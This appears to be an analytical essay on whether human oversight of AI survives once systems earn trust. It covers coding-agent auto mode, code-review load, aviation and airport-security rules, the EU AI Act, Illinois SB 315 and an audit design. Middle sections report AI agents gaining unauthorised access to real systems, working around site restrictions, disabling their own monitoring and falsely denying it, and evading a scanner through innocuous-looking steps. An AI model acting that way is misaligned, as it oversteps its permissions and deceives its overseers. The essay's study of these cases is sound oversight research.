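Real users may do better than the testers because their own code is at risk. They might also pay more attention if they saw only the few requests that the classifier flagged as doubtful. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't click "yes" to everything. However, they often reject a plan because they want something else, not because it is dangerous. The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often the classifier would block safe ones.

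In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. OpenAI's agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Claude Code users can switch back to manual approval, and the tool does so automatically if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

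The evidence for withdrawing supervision is better here than in most cases, because the company compared auto mode directly with human review. But human review set a very low standard. By these figures, the classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands and people miss 86%, so auto mode reduces harm unless agents attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands as before. That could conceivably happen when a programmer goes from closely supervising one agent to running a dozen all night.

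The other evidence for auto mode is weaker. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, and the software may have flagged different kinds of session in each. The company also commissioned 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with hidden instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. Fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded with no check, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. If repeating a scenario adds little information, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4% on the true success rate.

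Checking actions one at a time can also miss a problem that spans several of them. OpenAI described a model that got around a security scanner through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own. A person who approves one command at a time would have the same difficulty. OpenAI now also monitors the whole sequence of actions.

### When there is too much code to read

Even if nobody approves the agent's individual commands, colleagues can still review the code it produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that in June 2025 set out to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

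| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company met its target after ten months. He and colleagues attribute a gain of roughly 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the gain reached everyone at once, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI.

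The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Together with the shares in the table, this implies that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers commented on about as many pull requests per month as before, and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment.

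Overload explains this better than trust does. For the same author in the same month, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion, after adjustment for size. If reviewers had come to trust AI-written code, they should have commented less and finished sooner. Late in the study, however, the company began to let software approve some changes without a person. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews, also suggests that developers turn to AI reviewers because they have more pull requests to handle.

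In the same survey, 89% of developers checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they were reviewing were valid, and 79% used AI to understand the changes or guide their review. Between 13% and 23% let AI write review comments autonomously. An AI summary can help a hurried reviewer find the part that matters, but a reviewer who reads only the summary depends on one model to detect another model's mistakes.

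### What reversals can and cannot detect

The company's code did not get noticeably worse by one common measure, the share of pull requests that were reverts. Developers can submit a revert to undo a change that breaks something, and the share of reverts fell slightly over the study. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since developers would have had to undo a lot of code if much more of it had been broken.

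Reverts reveal only the problems that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the change. A security hole may stay hidden for years. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead, especially if later code depends on the faulty part. They rarely revert code just because it is hard to understand. Problems may also go unnoticed more often when fewer people have read the code.

Rapid growth in output can also hide a decline in quality. For example, a company that makes 1,000 changes a month and reverts 2% of them, each after three months, would have 20 reverts a month. Suppose output then doubles to 2,000 changes a month, and the share eventually reverted doubles to 4%. For the first three months, the company would still have only 20 reverts a month, because they relate to older changes, and reverts would fall from 2% of monthly output to 1%. They would then jump to 80 a month, or 4%.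 A flat or falling share is therefore most reassuring after output has been steady for a while, but output at the company in the study was still rising fast when the study ended.

### Open-source projects

Public software projects show a similar shift, with more variation. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data got no review at all. AI agents did most of the reviewing, and people often took part by giving an agent instructions rather than assessing the code themselves. A count of "human reviews" could therefore overstate how much independent checking people do.

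*On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the project's code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for pull requests written by people alone, as one would expect if newcomers need more checking.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. For pull requests with no trace of AI, the share reviewed by a person other than the author stayed near 80%. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for the heaviest users of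 automation, the rate dropped below 30%.

Fleet operators had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. Their rate is now about 50 points below the 80% norm, but about 30 points of that gap already existed in early 2024. People who were used to working without review seem to have been the most eager to automate, and review of their work then fell further.

Some reviewers spend more effort on AI code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This can be true even if other changes get no review, because the average includes only reviewed changes.

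### Do programmers learn less when AI does the work?

Reviewers can only judge code they understand, and at least one randomised trial suggests that programmers learn less when AI helps them write code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, but they were not significantly faster. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, a skill that supervisors of coding agents especially need.

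Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to score well, while those who handed over the whole task scored badly. The researchers did not assign these habits at random, so more capable programmers may have asked better questions. The trial is evidence of never-skilling on a small scale, but it doesn't show whether the gap lasts or whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

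Programmers also learn from one another through code review. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell by almost half, so programmers more often got an approval with no explanation. Automated comments could also teach them, but the study did not measure learning.

### Did trust run ahead of the evidence in 2026?

In some of the year's incidents, people had put too much trust in the test environment as well as in the AI. In a set of cybersecurity evaluations, an outside partner told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the models then gained unauthorised access to real systems.

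One of these incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. It found this fourth one after realising, while gathering material for the evaluator METR, that the search had missed some transcripts.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave a model internet access, as was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. This would be strong evidence that successful validation can erode oversight if the institute had allowed access because earlier tests went well, but it may simply have wanted realistic tests.

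Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In several, the model worked around a restriction or submitted a form when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact. Staff had given the model access to live sites before they knew how it would behave when it was blocked.

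In two cases at OpenAI, AI agents weakened oversight themselves, although no manager had cut supervision and no supervisor had stopped looking. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. A company that replaces human supervisors with monitoring software also has to prevent its agents from disabling that software.

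After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) had described how the company used a model to review its internal coding agents' work and pass suspicious cases to people. But the model reviewed each session only after it had ended, too late to stop a harmful action.

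### Did the companies restore oversight?

AI developers and testers have sometimes tightened human oversight, which suggests that it doesn't only erode. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR. After a model evaded its scanner, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards before relying on them again.

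These steps came after the harm, and most did not add people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The person who receives the alert can do more to prevent harm than someone who reads a report weeks later, but sees only what the classifier flags.

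Anthropic was also expanding auto mode during the same months, removing human approval from its customers' routine work while tightening control of its own tests. The two policies are compatible because a direct comparison had favoured auto mode, and the company had clear evidence that its tests were not secure.

Human reviewers could not have done all of this work anyway. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then examined more closely. A person working full time would have needed more than 75 years to review those at one minute each.

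People can still test the automated reviewer on cases where they already know the answer. Anthropic reports that its wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but finding four out of four is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 53%. The company could estimate this rate much better by planting a few hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

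## Which oversight commitments last after a system has earned trust?

Oversight commitments seem to last longest when they set a fixed minimum that the organisation bound by them cannot waive. For example, airlines must still have two pilots on large airliners, although autopilots have long been able to fly most of a route. AI companies, by contrast, can rewrite their own safety frameworks, and several have loosened promises within a few years of making them.

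An oversight commitment is a rule or promise that some form of human oversight will continue, whatever the system's record. An organisation can keep such a commitment for decades with a supervisor who never catches a problem, so it also matters whether anyone measures how well the oversight works and what restores it after a failure.

| Commitment | Fixed minimum | Who can waive it | Is the oversight measured? | What restores it |
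|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pilot rule | Two pilots | Aviation regulators | Yes, in simulator checks | Regulators have not withdrawn it |
| Manual-flying practice | Recent landings and set exercises | Aviation regulators | Yes, for the set exercises | Retraining |
| False threat images at airports | Depends on the country | Security regulators | Yes, during normal work | Retraining |
| EU AI Act | Two people for some biometric systems, otherwise none | Lawmakers, for policing and borders | Not required | Suspending the system |
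| Illinois's SB 315 | One audit a year | Lawmakers, though federal rules can replace it | Partly, against the company's own framework | Fines |
| AI companies' frameworks | Whatever the company chooses | The company | Mostly by the company | The company |

These few cases can't prove that a fixed minimum makes a commitment last. Commitments in aviation may also have lasted because pilots have strong unions and passengers can easily imagine a crash.

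### The two-pilot rule

European rules require two pilots on all commercial jets and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. On its project page, EASA gives technological progress and the industry's needs as reasons to study smaller crews.

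The agency commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this would be as safe as the present arrangement. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on earlier research, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, and concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

One problem is noticing when the lone pilot is unwell. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Sensors can track eyelids or heart rate, but Rutten and colleagues found none that could match another pilot, who also notices illogical actions and can ask questions. Software that looks for odd control inputs may have none to examine for long stretches of a quiet cruise.

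The sleeping pilot can also be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, yet pilots in the experiments found it unrealistic to stay out of decisions for a fixed period during an emergency. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act effectively. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.

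Nobody cross-checks a pilot who flies alone. In one simulated emergency, the lone pilot chose to divert to an unsuitable airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. In the other experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

Some of the evidence was more favourable. Grogginess had no observed effect on crews' performance after an interrupted rest, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not the rest had been cut short. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

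These results do not prove that flying with one pilot at the controls is less safe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so nobody could assess how well they would work. The burden of proof was decisive because the rule requires two pilots until somebody demonstrates equal safety, so missing evidence counted against the change. If a manager can instead cut supervisors whenever there is no proof of harm, missing evidence favours the cut.

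Dharma (2025) reported in *EASA suspends research on single-pilot operations* that the agency had stopped its research until cockpit technology improves. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, goes further and doubts that anyone could ever manage the new risks well enough. Its members' jobs are at stake, but its safety concerns largely match those of the independent researchers.

Even under the rule, one pilot may take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. In the survey, many pilots also described falling asleep or seeing a colleague do so. Regular simulator checks test whether the two pilots can work together, but the rule guarantees only that two qualified people are on board, not that both are awake.

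A weaker commitment, about cockpit staffing, lasted much less time. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. EASA then recommended that two people, including at least one pilot, stay in the cockpit at all times. In 2016 it let airlines decide after assessing the risks, and German airlines dropped the practice the next year. They may have had good reasons, since opening the cockpit door more often creates its own risks. But they could drop it only because EASA had recommended the practice instead of requiring it.

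### Which flying skills survive automation?

A second pilot helps only if both pilots can still fly when the automation fails. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The researchers first took away the automation that steers the aircraft. Pilots had to read the basic instruments and work the controls themselves, which only two of the 16 said they practised even sometimes. Most did well. During arrivals flown this way, they left the assigned course in only one of 48 cases, though they were more than ten knots off the assigned speed in seven. Speed errors were more common when they had to break off a landing and climb away, occurring in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two hand-flown versions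 of that manoeuvre.

Navigation was much worse. Pilots had to find their way using radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the route and draws it on a map. All had learned this in training, but none still practised it. Nearly all could operate the equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot avoided every serious navigation error.

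The researchers also secretly switched off the warnings that identify failed instruments, then introduced three failures. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they often struggled to diagnose the fault.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Wrong heading | 94% | 63% | 38% left their assigned heading |
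| False airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% triggered a stall warning |

The false airspeed was the hardest because no airspeed indicator on board was correct. Half of the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow the automation closely, and lose them if they let it work alone. The results fit this explanation, but pilots who concentrate better might both daydream less and navigate better, however they use automation.

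The study also did not measure the same pilots' skills before they became used to automation, so some may never have been good at diagnosing unusual faults. Sixteen pilots is a small sample, although Hansman, an outside expert quoted in Inside Science, called it reasonable for such expensive simulator work. The pattern matches a 1971 study in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost many of their mental ones.

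Training rules cover the physical skills best. European and American airline pilots generally need three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days, which mainly exercises skills that pilots retain well. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, to fly departures and arrivals manually, and to recover from stalls. These tasks are closer to what Casner's pilots found difficult.

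Even so, rehearsal may not prepare people for surprises. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better on the three failures than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines keep rehearsing the same few faults. If they are right, practice sessions should vary the fault and not tell people what to expect. Hospitals that schedule days without AI face the same problem, because a routine day may contain no difficult case.

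### False threats at airport security

Airport security can measure screeners' attention during normal work. On many X-ray machines, software occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The machine reveals that the threat was fake if the screener flags the bag, and reports a miss if the screener clears it. Managers can then estimate how many threats of this kind each screener catches, even if no real bomb ever comes through the airport.

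The false images should also make screeners more alert, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched simulated bags for tools. They missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of searching with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. They also found the same effect of rarity in newly trained US airport screeners.

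Evidence from real checkpoints is weaker. Real bombs are so rare that nobody can measure how much the false images help screeners find them. Screeners may also learn to recognize the software's images, or get good at spotting the weapons in its library but still miss a new design.

Good scores on false images may also be poor evidence of how well the rest of the checkpoint works. In 2015 the US press reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport security in 67 of 70 tests. In many of these tests, the investigators probably hid the item on their bodies, and false X-ray images don't test whether screeners would find it there. Airports need both kinds of test, since false images measure performance on one task every day and the undercover tests that cover the whole system happen a few times a year.

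### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Users must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes a marked-up text with the current wording of both articles.

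Neither article applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The regulation also exempts high-risk systems already in use by those dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore keep using an older hiring system for years without meeting the new oversight rules. The exemption gives companies time to adapt, but it favours the systems with the longest records, which people are most likely to have stopped watching closely.

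Article 14 sets a fixed minimum only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

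For other systems, oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks", and Article 26 lets organisations decide how to use their own resources. This flexibility makes sense because a hospital and a small recruitment firm need different arrangements. But an employer could also use it to cut a review team from ten people to one after a good year, arguing that the risk had fallen.

Nothing in the two articles requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. The Act requires developers to test the system against thresholds set in advance, but it doesn't require a similar test of the people overseeing it. For remote biometric identification, the system's logs must record who verified each match, but they don't have to record how carefully that person checked.

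The Act does require developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. In experiments, though, warnings have done much less to keep people alert than seeing the system fail. The 2026 regulation also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now have to take measures to support that knowledge.

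Article 26 is stronger after a failure. An organisation with reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the authorities. But somebody has to notice the risk first, which is harder with fewer or less attentive overseers. The Act also has no rule for how many people should oversee the system when it returns to use.

Together, the articles require a named and qualified overseer with the power to stop the system. They will ensure effective oversight only if regulators and courts read "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring evidence that oversight works.

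### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's SB 315 was signed on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), its strictest rules apply to developers that build the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. From 2028, an independent auditor must check every year whether the developer complies with the framework requirements.

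Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law's audit requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to outside verification. The company and the auditor may not have a financial stake in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, and the law sets rules on the auditor's access.

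The annual audit is a fixed minimum that a company can't waive, even if its models have behaved well. But a company can rely on federal rules instead if Illinois recognises them as at least equivalent and they also require independent audits. Neither California's nor New York's law requires a federal substitute to include independent audits.

The weakness is that the auditor measures compliance with a framework the company writes itself. The company may change the framework, as long as it publishes any important change with a justification within 30 days. The law's list of topics that the framework must cover includes risks from the company's own use of its models, but not a minimum number of human reviewers. If a company's framework promised that people would review 20% of risky actions, an auditor could check whether they did. But if the company then lowered the figure to 1%, the next audit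 could still find it fully compliant.

Public justification may still discourage such changes, because employees, customers and rival companies can read it. The auditor also has to examine internal controls, which could expose reviews that are documented but not really carried out. But the law does not require the auditor to plant a dangerous action and see whether anyone catches it.

Companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring might not meet that definition, even though one of them gave a false denial, because the added risk of catastrophe is hard to establish.

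The law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue, and for the largest developers the share is far smaller. Because the fines are so small relative to revenue, the law does more to reveal weak oversight than to restore it.

### AI companies' own frameworks

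AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, before any law required them. The frameworks mostly concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a company promises to have in place before it builds or releases a model with them. They are oversight commitments in a broad sense, since they set out when people will stop and check.

In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In May 2025, about a week before it released a model under stricter safeguards, the company narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered some employees with access to the systems that hold the model. In February 2026, it dropped the general promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that pausing while less careful companies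 continued would not make the world safer, and promised to publish regular risk reports instead.

OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision publicly. Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks and extended its treatment of models that might resist human control.

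Some of these revisions were probably improvements. The first frameworks were guesses about systems that did not yet exist, and a company that could never correct them would be stuck with its mistakes. The argument about rivals also has some merit, but it applies most strongly when competition is fiercest, which is when an outsider would most want the promise to hold.

Validation does not seem to have caused these changes. None of the companies said that good test results had made the safeguards unnecessary. The frameworks are better evidence that a promise is easily abandoned if the organisation that made it also decides when it no longer applies. Illinois's law will make such changes more visible but still allow them.

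### Can a human-oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. Green also found that the policies make faulty or controversial systems seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person overseeing them, and agencies and vendors can blame that person when something goes wrong.

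The second flaw depends on the first. If overseers caught most of the errors, a rule requiring oversight would be a good reason to accept the system. But if they catch few, the rule may lead an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

Working conditions make oversight harder. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green points out that the people who review banned Gmail accounts have many cases and little time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola similarly criticizes US policymakers, who are quickly adopting human review as their default safeguard for AI in government.

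The fatal Uber crash is an example of how blame can shift from a company to the person supervising its system. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the lone operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator had broken a clear rule, so the conviction had some justification. Still, the presence of a human supervisor drew attention away from company decisions, such as removing the second operator, that had made the supervisor's failure more likely and more dangerous.

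Green would have agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

People are worse at some kinds of oversight than others. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI tends to help when the people are better at the task than the AI. A rule that required human review only where it had been shown to help would avoid much of Green's criticism and be close to what Green proposes.

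Another reply is that overseers do more than catch errors. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several other roles, such as justifying a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, and slowing a process down. Someone who has lost a benefit may need an official who can listen and reverse the decision, even if that official would have missed the error on a first reading. These roles are a good reason to keep people involved, but they don't support the claim that people make the system accurate. An agency that wants overseers to fill several of these roles has to give staff time for each.

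Review by institutions also has limits, so somebody still has to watch the system in use. A public hearing before adoption can't detect a drop in accuracy two years later or stop an individual wrong decision.

Green's argument is convincing against rules that only require a person to be present, but much less so where someone regularly measures what that person catches, as airports do by showing screeners false threat images.

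### A worked design

Suppose an AI service approves 10,000 routine prescription renewals a month, and a large trial has found that 0.5% of its approvals are unsafe. It refers another 1,000 requests to doctors, including all those for high-risk drugs. A doctor needs five minutes to review an approval and ten minutes to review a referral. Reviewing everything would take 1,000 hours a month, including 833 for the approvals. These numbers are invented, but a real service could do the same calculation with its own.

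**Random audit.** Each month, software picks 750 approvals at random and mixes them with the requests that the AI has passed on. Doctors judge them all without seeing what the AI decided, and a second doctor confirms any error before it counts. If doctors catch 80% of unsafe approvals, they should find about three a month at the AI's normal error rate of 0.5% (750 × 0.005 × 0.8) and about 12 if the rate rises to 2%.

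The service needs a threshold between three and 12. When errors are rare and independent, the chance of finding exactly k of them is about e^(−m)mᵏ/k!, where m is the average number. Adding up these chances for a threshold of eight gives the following results.

| AI's true error rate | Errors found on average | Chance of finding eight or more in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 6 | 26% |
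| 2% | 12 | 91% |

The audit would give a false alarm about once every seven years and would usually detect a fourfold rise in errors within a month. A doubling would take longer to detect, but the chance of at least one alarm within six months is about 83%.

The sample size needed depends on how attentive the doctors are. If they caught every error, 600 approvals would give the same results. A service that wrongly assumed they did and audited only 600 would have a 74% chance of detecting the rise to 2%.

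The service has to measure how many unsafe renewals its doctors catch, so each month it adds requests for 50 fictional patients whose renewals would be unsafe. It tells doctors straight afterwards whether they caught each one, and no pharmacy receives these requests. If doctors normally catch 80%, they will catch 33 or fewer in only about 1.4% of months. If their true rate falls to 60%, this will happen in about 84% of months, so 33 is a reasonable point at which to act.

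Somebody other than the doctors' manager should write the test cases, which should include new kinds of error. Otherwise, doctors may learn to recognise the fictional patients, as airport screeners may learn to recognise false images.

**Unaided practice.** Doctors exercise their judgement when they assess cases without seeing the AI's answer, but the AI has still chosen the questions and gathered the information. Each doctor therefore also handles ten renewals a month without the AI, starting with the conversation with the patient. A few of these patients are actors with a problem the doctor has not rehearsed. The pilots in Casner's study could operate their equipment but lost track of the wider situation, so doctors should practise finding out what is wrong as well as deciding what to do.

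**Minimum staff.** The service has six doctors who each spend a third of their time on it and the rest in ordinary clinics. If a full-time doctor has 130 hours a month for such work, the six together provide 260. The audit and test cases take 67 hours, the requests the AI passes on take 167, and ten 15-minute practice interviews per doctor take 15. The total is 249 hours, about a quarter of the time needed to review everything.

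Two full-time doctors could do the same work as six part-time doctors, but the six can do much more in an emergency. If all six moved to the service full time, they would have 780 hours, enough to handle the passed-on requests and review about 7,400 of the 10,000 approvals. The other 2,600 or so would have to wait or go to the patients' own doctors. A service that kept only two doctors could not keep a promise to restore full review.

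**Trigger for restoring supervision.** Doctors go back to reviewing every approval before it reaches a pharmacy if any of these things happens:

- The monthly audit finds eight or more errors.
- A patient suffers serious harm that the AI probably caused.
- The company updates the model or adds new drugs.

If doctors catch 33 or fewer of the test cases, the problem is their attention, and giving them more cases to review could make it worse. The service should reduce each doctor's caseload, retrain the doctors and bring in outside reviewers until the catch rate recovers.

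Managers can't overrule the triggers. Full review ends only when doctors have checked at least 3,000 approvals and found no more than 18 errors among the first 3,000. If doctors still catch 80% of errors, an AI whose error rate has returned to 0.5% has a 96% chance of passing this test, while one whose rate remains at 1% has a 13% chance.

The parts of this design do not have equally good evidence behind them.

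| Part | Evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Strong: the size follows from standard statistics | Errors may come in clusters, and doctors may share the AI's blind spots |
| Inserted test cases | Good for measuring attention, moderate for improving it | Whether catching false errors helps people to catch real ones |
| Unaided practice | Moderate: some skills fade without use | How much practice is enough, and whether ten cases a month would do |
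| Minimum staff | Weak: a few accidents and the calculation above | Whether doctors could really leave their clinics at short notice |
| Trigger | Strong for the error thresholds, weak for the rest | Whether managers would obey it when patients are waiting |

The largest gap is rare disasters, which a monthly sample would probably miss. If one approval in 10,000 would kill somebody, a sample of 750 has only about a 7% chance of including such an approval. To detect these deaths, the service would need to compare its patients' hospital admissions with those of similar patients elsewhere, as Utah could do for its pilot. The service could also learn how much practice doctors need by randomly giving some five unaided cases a month and others 20, then comparing how many new test cases each group catches.
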